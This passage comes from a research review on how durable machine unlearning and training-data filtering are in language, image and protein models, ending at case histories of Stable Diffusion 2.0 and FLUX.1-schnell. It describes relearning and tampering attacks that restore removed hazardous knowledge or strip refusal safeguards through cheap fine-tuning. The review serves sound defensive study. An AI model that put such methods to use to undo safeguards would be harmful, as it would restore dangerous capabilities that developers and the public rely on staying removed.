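Users may be able to restore removed knowledge without training on any of it. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) used unlearning to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from two language models. They then fine-tuned the models on general background from public articles, making sure that none of this text answered a test question. GPT-4 rated the models' answers to 70 questions from 1 to 10. Unlearning by gradient ascent, which is gradient difference without the retain set, had lowered the average rating to 1.27, and fine-tuning raised it to 6.2, close to the original model's level. GPT-4 judged whether the answers were relevant and well written, so an expert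 might have found them less useful.

Fine-tuning also brought back unlearned knowledge of Harry Potter. The team unlearned the books from a model, then fine-tuned it on passages that never mentioned Hermione Granger. When asked who campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily" before the fine-tuning and "Hermione Granger" after it. Recovery worked more than 70 per cent of the time after light unlearning, but longer unlearning made it harder.

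To find out why, Hu and colleagues trained a model on strings of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" kept recurring. They unlearned the strings, then retrained the model on text that stopped at "Anthony". When the pair had appeared seven times in the original text, the model added "Mark" by itself every time after 17 steps of retraining, but it never did so when the pair had appeared only once. Unlearning had made each name less likely but had left the link between them, so retraining on one name also brought back the other.

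In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that whether fine-tuning revives a removed subject depends more on the form of the sentences in the new text than on how closely related its topic is, though the topic had seemed to matter most. They used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, and made a model forget ten of them. The test was to name an author from a birthplace and a date of birth. They retrained one copy of the model on other questions about the same authors, and another on questions that asked for the names of different authors.

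The second copy recovered far more of the forgotten names. After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, even long retraining on questions about the same authors brought back none of the names, whereas retraining on name questions about other authors brought them back in a few steps. This is surprising because the text about the same authors contained their names. One answer gave an author's full name and the city of his birth in a single sentence. The unlearning seems to have suppressed a way of answering a certain kind of question, and retraining on that kind of question undid it. The celebrity portraits that brought back erased faces in *Unstable Unlearning* also had captions in the same form as the test prompts.

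Yoon and colleagues also re-examined BLUR, a benchmark whose results had suggested that topic was the main cause of relearning. Its more relevant texts were also longer, so the models trained on them for more steps. When the number of steps was the same for every text, training on "Lorem ipsum" filler restored Harry Potter trivia about as well as training on descriptions of Harry Potter. They propose paraphrasing the forget set into many sentence forms before unlearning it, which reduced accidental relearning and made unlearning faster. The facts in TOFU, like Deeb and Roger's birthdays, are taught by fine-tuning, but they came back, so whatever protected the birthdays does not protect all fine-tuned facts.

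### Dormant examples in image classifiers

The ideal comparison for an unlearned model is one that was never trained on the material. For a large language model, that means repeating the original training, which hardly anyone can afford. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) instead used small image classifiers, which they could retrain in about three hours. Their main experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. The forget set was 500 pictures of aeroplanes.

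The researchers chose pictures of unusual aeroplanes because any competent classifier recognises a typical aeroplane whether or not it trained on that picture. Typical pictures therefore can't be used to test forgetting. A classifier retrained from scratch without the unusual pictures classified a little under half of them correctly. Several unlearning methods lowered the original classifier's accuracy on them to about the same level, so the methods appeared to have worked.

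The team then fine-tuned each classifier on the retained pictures alone. Accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 100 per cent for methods including SCRUB, random relabelling and circuit breakers, a method first designed for language models. The accuracy of the classifier retrained from scratch did not change. Since the fine-tuning included none of the forgotten pictures, the extra accuracy must have come from something left in the weights. The same contrast appeared when the forget set came from all ten classes, and with other datasets and a larger network. Fine-tuning on pictures the classifier had never seen restored less accuracy than fine-tuning on the retained ones.

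A common privacy test did not detect any of this. The test predicts from a model's outputs whether a picture was in the training data, and for most of the unlearned classifiers it did little better than chance.

What did predict resistance was how far unlearning had moved the weights. Siddiqui and colleagues measured this in two ways. The first was the straight-line distance ‖θ₀ − θ_u‖ between the original weights θ₀ and the unlearned weights θ_u. The second looked at the models in between,

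(1 − m) θ₀ + m θ_u,

as m goes from 0 to 1. If all of these work well, the two models are "linearly connected", and ordinary training can easily slide from one back to the other. If accuracy collapses somewhere along the way, there is a barrier between them. The classifier retrained from scratch was on the far side of a barrier, and so were the more resistant unlearned ones. SCRUB's was not. Distance was the better guide of the two, because a method designed to create a barrier produced a large one with little movement and resisted relearning less well.

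The team used this to develop new methods. The simplest, weight distortion, adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retained pictures to repair the damage. The table compares it with an older method that trains on the retained pictures while steadily shrinking the weights. An epoch is one pass through the data.

| Method | Epochs of unlearning | Accuracy on forgotten pictures, before and after fine-tuning | Accuracy on new pictures after fine-tuning |
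|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking weights | 1 | 100% → 100% | 93.7% |
| Shrinking weights | 100 | 41.8% → 66.1% | 92.8% |
| Weight distortion | 1 | 43.5% → 61.1% | 90.1% |
| Weight distortion | 100 | 45.8% → 58.6% | 89.6% |

Weight distortion works after a single epoch, which saves time because 100 epochs of unlearning took nearly as long as training a new classifier. It lowers general accuracy by three or four points, and some of the forgotten knowledge still comes back. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the methods that best resisted relearning were also the least accurate overall.

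How far the weights move is a useful warning sign, but it can't prove that anything is gone. Reordering a network's neurons, together with their connections, can move the weights a long way without changing the knowledge in the network or how it learns. The experiments also concern individual pictures in small classifiers, and a body of knowledge in a language model is much harder to define.

### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

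A developer can also get far from the original weights by abandoning them and using distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). Companies routinely do this to make cheaper models. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that it also makes unlearning last longer.

They first asked whether a model that behaves as if it had never learnt something differs from one that never learnt it. They trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they later fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learnt it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights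 and copied the same outputs, learnt Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. This supports Rosati and colleagues' point that models giving identical answers can relearn at very different speeds. Here the difference came from what was left in the old weights.

In practice, a developer has no English-only model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning methods to remove Korean from the bilingual model, then distilled the result into a student with random weights. The teacher's weights still encode Korean, but the student learns only from the teacher's outputs, which contain very little of it. The students relearned Korean far more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The same approach worked for a model that had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The approach worked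 less well when the initial unlearning was poor.

The drawback is that the developer has to train a model from scratch. A cheaper version, called UNDO, only partly damages the unlearned weights before repairing them by distillation:

θ_damaged = (1 − a) θ_unlearned + a b N,

where N is random noise and b its scale. With a = 0 nothing changes, and with a = b = 1 the student starts from nothing. Larger values of a gave more resistance and took more computing. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80 per cent of the computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data, where filtering means sorting all of it. This is close to Siddiqui and colleagues' weight distortion, except that UNDO repairs the model by copying the unlearned version.

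The results on hazardous knowledge are weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, and tested it on WMDP. Relearning slowed down, but scores on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell by 4.88 per cent on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. The team blames the short repair stage, which used text amounting to 0.015 per cent of the model's original training data. A company with more computing power may well do better, but this experiment doesn't show by how much. Unlearning first adds little cost for a company that already plans to distill its model.

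### Moving the change to where relearning is slow

A more recent attempt at repair modifies the original weights but tries to target the changes better. Across many texts, a model's representations vary mostly along a few directions, the dominant components, while many minor components account for the rest of the variation. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tracked both kinds in Llama 3.1 8B. Unlearning had mainly shifted the dominant components. Relearning often reversed more than 90 per cent of that shift, but much less of the change in the minor components.

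Their explanation is that texts of all sorts share the dominant components, so almost any related training text pulls on them. In a simplified model of training, they derive that the share of a change that relearning reverses along one component is roughly

1 − exp(−k σ² T),

where σ² is how much representations vary along that component, T is the number of relearning steps and k is a constant. Suppose k σ² is 0.1 for a dominant component. Ten steps then reverse 63 per cent of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variation, ten steps reverse 1 per cent, and it takes a thousand to get to 63.

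Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant components from the representations before calculating the forget loss, so that the loss acts on the remaining components. They combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of the layers thought to store facts away from their original values. They also tried adding CIR, a 2025 technique by Sondej and Yang that removes dominant components from the weight updates. They used Deeb and Roger's test, with held-out cybersecurity questions from WMDP.

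| Method | General knowledge (MMLU) | Held-out questions after unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 57.6% (no unlearning) | – |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.4% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
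| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

After relearning, the best combination scored less than seven points above guessing and kept nearly all the model's general knowledge, a large improvement on RMU. CIR contributed most of the gain, lowering MLP Breaking's score after relearning from 55.8 to 37.2 per cent. MCU lowered it by another 5.6 points, but barely helped without CIR.

Xiao and colleagues argue that even unlimited relearning could not reliably rebuild the minor components, because the effects of different training texts would cancel out. Their argument applies to recovering facts that are not in the retraining data. Someone who has the removed facts can still teach them to the model directly.

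### Why estimates of resistance disagree

Xiao and colleagues tested their own method, and results from a method's creators have often proved unreliable in this field. Casper and colleagues had noticed that creators say their defences withstand thousands of steps, while outsiders find that they withstand several hundred. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set out to explain this gap in *TAMPERBENCH*.

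The size of a training step depends on settings that the tester chooses, so a defence that survives a thousand small steps may fail after fifty large ones. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a defence designed to withstand fine-tuning. After a wide search over training settings, they got accuracy as high as from fine-tuning the undefended model. Siddiqui and colleagues found that another such defence, TAR, gave their image classifiers no added resistance. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (ICLR 2025), Qi, Wei and colleagues showed more generally that small changes in how they ran a test could make defences that had looked durable fail.

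The creators of defences also use different tests. Hossain and colleagues checked which of three common safety measures had been used to evaluate four well-known defences, and found that no two defences had been evaluated with the same one. TamperBench uses the same procedure for every test. It covers 21 open-weight language models and nine kinds of tampering, from harmless fine-tuning to deliberate training on harmful examples, and runs 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and tampering method. Five of the models are versions of Llama 3 with added defences, using weights that the defences' creators released.

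All 21 models became more compliant with harmful requests under at least one kind of tampering. In the worst case, each scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully it complied, while losing no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general ability. Without that limit on lost ability, some tampered models looked dangerous because they agreed to everything, even though the tampering had left them too damaged to be of much help.

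TamperBench measures refusal, though, so its results are weak evidence of whether unlearned knowledge returns. The two problems overlap when a defence leaves the knowledge in the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that simple methods that needed few resources defeated published defences because the models still held the knowledge.

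Whether an unlearned capability appears to return can depend on the form of the question. Hu and colleagues easily restored an RMU model's ability to pick the right answer from a list, but could not get it to complete sentences on the same subject. Most of the recovery figures above come from multiple-choice tests, but someone who wants a capability back usually needs the model to write out the answer.

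The number of steps an unlearned model takes to recover a subject, however carefully measured, is hard to interpret without knowing how many steps a model that never learned the subject would need. If the unlearned model takes 300 steps and the other would need 350, the unlearning was nearly perfect, but if the other would need 50,000, the unlearning achieved almost nothing. Deeb and Roger designed their held-out facts largely to avoid needing this baseline. Siddiqui and colleagues and Lee and colleagues could train the comparison model only because their models were small.

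## Experiments on models that never saw the material

Most unlearning experiments don't include a model that never learned the subject. Filtering the subject out of the training data produces one. If the filter works, anyone who wants the capability has to teach it to the model.

Estimates of how much text it takes to teach a filtered model the missing material range from 0.0005 to 2.5 per cent of its original training text, a factor of about five thousand. Much of the spread arises because the teams defined recovery differently. None of the attacks needed much computing, so filtering protects a model mainly when the missing text is hard to get.

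### Taking a subject out of the training text

*Deep Ignorance* describes an attempt to train language models that knew nothing about biology bordering on weapons research. The filtering began with 24,453 documents on such subjects, which the creators of the WMDP test had collected for unlearning. A language model extracted key terms from these documents, and a program then searched every document in the training corpus for them. About 92 per cent of the documents in the corpus contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept without further checks.

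A word list can flag both a paper on enhancing viruses and a food hygiene leaflet that mentions pathogens, so the second stage is a classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. It estimates the probability that each flagged document contains the unwanted kind of knowledge, and the program drops documents above a chosen threshold. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 high-end graphics processors, and the classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train a model.

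Training had two phases, the first on 500 billion tokens of web text and the second on 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialist material. The "strong" filter deleted every document the word list flagged, which came to 8.4 per cent of documents in the first phase and 9.4 per cent in the second. The "weak" filter did the same in the first phase, but in the second it added the second filtering stage, the classifier, and deleted 5.0 per cent. Both filters must have removed a good deal of harmless biology, which the team preferred to letting hazardous documents through.

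They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered text, 550 billion tokens each. They had to revise the WMDP test before using it, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on its biology questions. They kept 868 questions that other models could not guess from the options alone. They made a second test in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models scored above chance on the first test and at chance on the second, with no noticeable loss of general knowledge.

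### Ten thousand steps, and an open book

The team attacked the models by fine-tuning them on two passes through the 24,453 documents, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens in total. The attack was well targeted because the same documents had supplied the word list, but the filtered models still resisted it better than any model with only a post-training defence. The 305 million tokens are the length of the test and don't show when the knowledge came back.

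In perhaps its most telling result, *Deep Ignorance* reports that fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text made no difference to the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that trains adapters to scramble a model's internal response to hazardous text. In other experiments, image models that had been made to forget guns could generate them again after training on pictures of a dog, and language models recalled forgotten authors after training on questions about other authors. The filtered models apparently had little hazardous knowledge for unrelated training to revive.

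A model that never learned a fact can still use it if the prompt supplies it. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract into the prompt. Filtered models then answered well, as the unfiltered model did. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the abstract, but fine-tuning restored that ability. No defence the team tried, alone or combined, withstood fine-tuning together with supplied text.

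How much this matters depends on what the user could have done without the model. The team designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract, and notes that a person with a search tool could look things up without the model. Real projects are harder because they involve finding and combining many papers. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than novices at searching the web for answers in their field, and they suspect the same is true of models. If so, a model that never learned the material would be less useful with a search tool than one that did, but they knew of no direct test on large models.

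The team also mixed falsified versions of the hazardous documents into the training text, to teach the models false information rather than only leave them ignorant, but found no convincing benefit. The false documents often raised test scores, possibly because text that sounded like biology helped the models exploit quirks of the test.

### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter must keep or drop whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured how wasteful that is, again using medicine as the stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their document classifier flagged 18 per cent of a web corpus as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were about medicine. About 77 per cent of all the documents contained at least some medical tokens. Even stray passages can teach a model something. GPT-2, an early OpenAI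 model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

They therefore filtered individual tokens, which meant labelling them first. They used a tool that breaks a larger model's internal activity into thousands of features, each described in words, and picked out about 600 medical ones. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. Neighbouring tokens could then qualify more easily, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" would count. Labelling an entire corpus this way would take too much computation, so they used a labelled sample to train a small classifier. The classifier reads text in both directions because a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or computing, depending on the words around it.

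The filter then either masks the medical tokens or removes them. With masking, the model reads the tokens but never trains to predict them. With removal, a placeholder also replaces them, so the model never sees them.

Rathi and Radford express the effect as a compute slowdown. They measure how badly a model predicts medical text, a quantity known as its loss. If C_f is the computing spent on a filtered model and C_b is the computing with which an unfiltered model would reach the same loss, the slowdown is

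C_f / C_b.

After token removal, the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

The researchers increased the training text in proportion to the number of parameters, so training compute grew roughly with the square of the parameter count. By that rule, the document-filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model of 330 million parameters. The token-filtered model was about as good as one of 22 million, which is smaller than the smallest model in their main series, at 61 million. The 7,000 figure therefore seems to rest on extending a trend line past the models they trained, and it is less reliable as an exact number than as a sign of the rough size of the gap.

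When asked how adults usually get botulism, the document-filtered model wrote about contaminated food but made several mistakes, while a model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

The slowdown measures how little medicine a model learns during its original training, or pretraining, not how hard the filter is to undo afterwards. Rathi and Radford tested that separately by fine-tuning the models on medical papers from PubMed until their loss matched the unfiltered model's. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, the standard unlearning method. Undoing masking took three times as many, and undoing document filtering only 1.5 times. Token removal was about nine times as durable as document filtering, which is a useful gain but far smaller than the 230-fold difference one would expect from the slowdown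 figures.

Filtering was roughly ten times less effective when it began only after 40 per cent of pretraining than when it began at the start. Deliberately flipping even a small share of the labels also weakened filtering considerably, although a classifier set to remove far more than necessary made up for some of its errors.

### Training against the subject

Glarou and Jaggi combined filtering with training against the removed material. They took the most medical documents out of the corpus, up to 20 per cent of its tokens. Then, after every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they took one step in reverse on the most medical of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them.

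As a result, their largest model needed twenty times as much PubMed text to catch up as one with filtering alone. This ratio grew with model size, from about three at 113 million parameters to thirteen at 521 million and twenty at a billion. Filtering alone did not improve with size, as the smallest model needed 0.13 million tokens to catch up and the largest needed 0.10 million. They used a gentler suppression setting for the billion-parameter model, so the last step of the trend isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. In that model, suppression did only slightly more damage to biology, the nearest subject, than filtering alone did.

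Token filtering worked less well here than in Rathi and Radford's own tests. Undoing it in a model with a billion parameters took 0.23 million tokens, about twice as many as undoing document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi suggest combining token filtering with suppression but did not test the combination.

All these methods depend on labels, which are often wrong. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, report that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier was set to catch 98 per cent of hazardous documents, only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Their own method, selective gradient masking, is meant to handle the opposite error, in which hazardous documents go unlabelled.

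The method reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. In the main experiment, on a model trained on Wikipedia, the subject was biology and the reserved part included one of the 32 attention heads in each layer. Training on articles labelled as biology changes only the reserved weights. During training on articles confidently labelled as something else, the reserved weights are switched off so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled articles can change any of the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

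Those weights already handle the subject, so they also absorb most of what the model learns from documents that the labels missed. In a test with English and Spanish stories, the team tried to remove Spanish but left a fifth of it, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The finished model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. An ordinary filter would have let the model learn from all 144 million. The Wikipedia version needed about 5 per cent more computing to reach the same general ability.

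In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) developed a related approach that adds a separate module to the network for each subject and steers that subject into it. They tested it on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Removing a module left a model close to one trained on filtered data, and it resisted fine-tuning better than models treated with unlearning. A developer could train once, keep the full model for approved users and publish the weights without the module.

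### What share of the original training undoes a filter

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, extended the test to models trained on protein sequences. These models learn to fill in missing parts of a sequence, much as a text model predicts words, and biologists use them to judge the effect of mutations. The team trained models of up to three billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. Filtering lowered performance on viral proteins more in larger models, while performance on other proteins was largely unaffected. Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance at every model size.

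The table lists these results alongside the others. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained their models on about 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 20.6 billion tokens for the largest model.

| Experiment | Measure of recovery | Fine-tuning tokens | Pretraining tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, strict filtering | Loss on Wikipedia biology | 92 million | 3.7 billion | 2.5% |
| Maiwald and colleagues, largest model | Loss on viral proteins | Up to 1.4 billion | 315 billion | Up to 0.4% |
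| *Deep Ignorance* | Questions about facts (test ended here) | 305 million | 550 billion | 0.055% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering and suppression | Loss on PubMed | 2.09 million | 20.6 billion | 0.01% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | Loss on PubMed | 0.10 million | 20.6 billion | 0.0005% |

By this measure, the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood about a hundred times as much retraining as Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model. However, the two tests measure different things. To answer a question about a particular virus, a model needs the relevant fact, which has to appear in the fine-tuning text. Loss is an average over every token, and much of a medical paper is ordinary words and standard academic phrasing, so a model can lower its loss without learning such facts.

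Glarou and Jaggi's target was also fairly easy to reach. The unfiltered model had learned from educational web pages, without any fine-tuning on PubMed. The filtered model only had to match that model's loss, and some of its first 100,000 tokens probably taught it what a journal article looks like. A model could match the loss this way and still be worse at answering medical questions.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because Shilov and colleagues also matched loss and found the largest share of all. The difference may be due to their test articles, which came from Wikipedia, like all the model's training text, so the model had to learn only the biology and not the style. The unfiltered model had been trained on about 137 million tokens of biology, 3.7 per cent of the corpus. Recovery took 92 million, two-thirds of that amount, which suggests that undoing the filter was close to teaching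 the subject from scratch.

Their fine-tuning also used 260,000 biology tokens a step, compared with about 30,000 in *Deep Ignorance*, but lasted only 350 steps. Glarou and Jaggi, by contrast, searched for the training settings that reached the target with the fewest tokens. The experiments also covered different subjects and used models that differed in size by a factor of 27. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

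The cost of restoring a capability depends on how many tokens of training it takes, so expressing that training as a share of pretraining can mislead, even within one study. In Glarou and Jaggi's models, the share needed to undo filtering fell more than tenfold from the smallest to the largest, mostly because the largest had been pretrained on nine times as much text. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed a smaller share, but Maiwald and colleagues, who gave every model the same amount of pretraining, found that larger models needed a larger share.

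It is safest to compare defences within the same test, but the results still vary. Filtering beat the best post-training defences by more than ten times in *Deep Ignorance*. It beat RMU by about seven times in Shilov and colleagues' experiment and by 1.5 times in Rathi and Radford's, where only token removal did much better. Filtering seems to last longer than unlearning, but nobody can yet predict how much longer for a new model and subject.

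### The price of computing and the price of text

The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost $170 at the $5 per processor-hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. They take the 17 hours to cover all four of the paper's fine-tuning runs, which would put a single run at about $50. Either amount is too small to stop anyone with a serious purpose. The *Deep Ignorance* team acknowledges that someone equipped to run 100 steps could run several thousand more for very little money.

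The *Deep Ignorance* team puts more hope in the scarcity of good text. WMDP reports that its datasets and evaluations cost over $200,000, and the team infers that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. The $200,000 is a poor guide to an attacker's costs, because it also paid for thousands of exam questions and for work on cybersecurity and chemistry, which an attacker in biology would not need. On the other hand, WMDP deliberately leaves out the most dangerous material, which is presumably harder to find and check. Casper and colleagues leave open whether data is a meaningful barrier at all, a doubt that partly concerns Stephen Casper's own work, since he also co-led *Deep Ignorance*.

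That barrier is absent for proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are public. Restoring the largest model's performance cost $47 to $79 in computing. The estimate excludes the work of finding and preparing the data, and Maiwald and colleagues think this exclusion is reasonable for proteins but perhaps not for other subjects. They measured how well the model predicted viral proteins and do not claim to know how much that would help anyone cause harm.

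Filtering adds little to the computing part of *c*, the cost of restoring a capability, but may add a great deal to the data part. Suppose the computing costs $170 and collecting the text costs $50,000. Making fine-tuning take ten times longer would raise the total by about 3 per cent, while a leaked copy of the text would cut it by more than 99 per cent for everyone who obtained it. *Deep Ignorance* released its models but not the documents it had filtered out. Maiwald and colleagues released neither their models nor the withheld data.

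Scarce text also limits the open-book attack, because someone who has no hazardous paper to fine-tune on has none to put in the prompt either. Some evidence suggests that controlling data could work. Leaving some virus families out of the training data for a 650-million-parameter protein model mainly reduced its performance on those families, and the model did not make up the loss by generalising from the others. Fine-tuning the team's largest filtered model on permitted data, to predict the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, also improved its predictions for viral proteins a little, but they stayed well behind those of an unfiltered model given the same training.

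### Which subjects can be filtered

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data works best on whole fields of science or engineering. It does not seem to produce durable safeguards against narrow scientific topics or simple propensities, such as writing abuse or going along with harmful requests. Developers have filtered data for open releases including the image model Stable Diffusion 2.0 and gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues cite a test on gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective. They caution that developers rarely say how much they removed, which makes it hard to know why one filter worked and another didn't.

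*Deep Ignorance* offers an explanation for the contrast between scientific knowledge and propensities such as rudeness. A scientific fact is precise and appears in only a few documents, so a filter can plausibly catch most of them. Being rude takes no special knowledge, and a model that has never read an insult has still read the words that make one up, along with plenty of text about anger and contempt. In the paper's tests, models that another group had trained on text filtered for harmful content did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models.

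Rathi and Radford found that a model doesn't need to have seen medical material to learn to refuse questions about it. After token removal, their model learned to refuse medical questions about twice as readily as the unfiltered one, while still answering ordinary requests, apparently because it could tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Some researchers had argued that a model needs to have seen bad material to recognise and refuse it, which may be true of toxicity.

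Narrow topics are probably harder to keep out because the model still knows the material around them. A model that knows all of virology except one family of viruses has much less to learn than one that lacks the whole field. But broadening the filter has diminishing returns. In the 650-million-parameter protein model, Maiwald and colleagues compared leaving out only proteins from viruses that infect humans with leaving out all viral proteins and other proteins closely related to them. The second filter removed 42 times as many proteins but had only 1.6 times the effect on viral proteins overall.

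Removing a whole field from the training data does not guarantee that the capability stays removed. Glarou and Jaggi removed a fifth of their corpus to exclude medicine, and by their measure the model caught up after about a novel's worth of text.

Casper and colleagues list computer security among the unsolved cases, because breaking into a system and defending it require much of the same knowledge. A filter that removed knowledge of how to attack systems would also remove much of the knowledge needed to defend them, and would give many legitimate users a reason to want the capability back.

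## Case histories of open releases with something taken out

In a laboratory, researchers try to restore a removed capability as part of the experiment, but after a real release it comes back only if someone outside the developer wants it enough to do the work or pay for it. Four releases between 2022 and 2025 had different outcomes. Users of Stable Diffusion 2.0 protested the removal of nudity, and most seem to have stayed with an older version. A hobbyist with an anonymous donor used about 105,000 processor-hours to make a version of FLUX.1-schnell with better anatomy. A company retrained DeepSeek's R1 to discuss Chinese politics. Nobody is publicly known to have restored the hazardous biology that OpenAI filtered out of gpt-oss.

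### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the version people already had

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, about three months after the original. It trained the new version on pictures from LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned images from the web, after filtering out explicit images. A detector scored each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be explicit. Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, a catalogue entry for the follow-up version, gives the cut-off as 0.1, so the filter removed even pictures scored as unlikely to be explicit.

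Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, said the purpose was to protect against child abuse. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he told users, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. (NSFW, "not safe for work", mostly means sexual content.) A model that can draw both can combine them, and Stability AI could not block such requests once it gave the weights away, so it had to leave out one or the other. The worry was reasonable, since Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

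Meyer (2022) reported in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint* that some users called the removal censorship. A moderator of Unstable Diffusion, a community project for explicit images, argued that nobody stops an artist's brush from painting certain things and that the new tools should be no different. The group planned to break away from Stable Diffusion and crowdfund unrestricted models.

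Users were also angry that they could no longer ask for a picture "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a fantasy artist whose name had become common in prompts. Mostaque said this was a side effect of version 2.0's new text encoder, whose training data contained few artists and celebrities. The Algorithmic Bridge's newsletter article *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* instead reports that Stability AI removed famous modern artists' names from the picture labels. In both accounts, the artworks themselves stayed in the data. The model had therefore probably lost the link between a name and a style rather than the ability to paint in that style, much as happens when an erasure method edits only the connection between words and picture.

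Mostaque told critics that they could fine-tune explicit content back in. He compared the model to a pizza base to which others would add toppings, and said that adding content to a model is much easier than taking it out. Stability AI does not seem to have meant the removal to last. It kept explicit content out of the version it published and left responsibility for any added later with whoever added it. But this fits badly with Mostaque's reason for the filter, because fine-tuning explicit pictures into a model that can still depict children recreates the combination he wanted to avoid.

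The company then partly reversed the removal itself. It made version 2.1 by training version 2.0 for another 55,000 steps with the old cut-off and 155,000 steps with a cut-off of 0.98. The looser filter let in everything except pictures that the detector was almost certain were explicit. This probably readmitted swimwear, some classical nudes and many ordinary pictures of people, but little pornography. If each step used 2,048 pictures, the figure Microsoft gives for version 2, the looser training covered about 317 million pictures, counting repeats, a scale few hobbyists could have matched.

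The limited evidence suggests that users rejected the new version instead of repairing it. The Algorithmic Bridge reported that people on the main Stable Diffusion forum were calling version 2 "a step back" and "a regression", and predicted that apps would not switch to it straight away despite its technical improvements. One reader replied that only companies could afford the training needed to add art and nudity back. Version 1.5, which had both, was free to download and already on many people's computers.

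The forecast made at release did not measure how many people used each version, and reliable adoption figures are hard to find. Most of the concept-erasure experiments described earlier used version 1.4 or 1.5, and the *SPQR* comparison of several generations skipped from 1.5 to XL, which is weak evidence that version 2 was less widely used. Researchers may have avoided version 2 because a model that produces little nudity is poorly suited to testing the removal of nudity, but the small amount of nudity also gave some hobbyists a reason to avoid it.

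Anyone who already had version 1.5 could easily go back to it. Restoring what the filter had removed from version 2.0 therefore made sense only for users who wanted that version's other improvements, and many did not think much of those. So few people had a reason to find out how hard the filter was to undo.

### FLUX.1-schnell and an anonymous donor

FLUX.1-schnell, a 12-billion-parameter image model from the German company Black Forest Labs, had a poor reputation for drawing bodies. One user in the Hugging Face discussion *it did only anime then suddenly it did photo too?* said it had been the worst model for anatomy until a more recent one came out. It isn't clear what Black Forest Labs filtered, if anything. The company may have removed nude pictures from the training data, or the model may have learned anatomy badly for other reasons.

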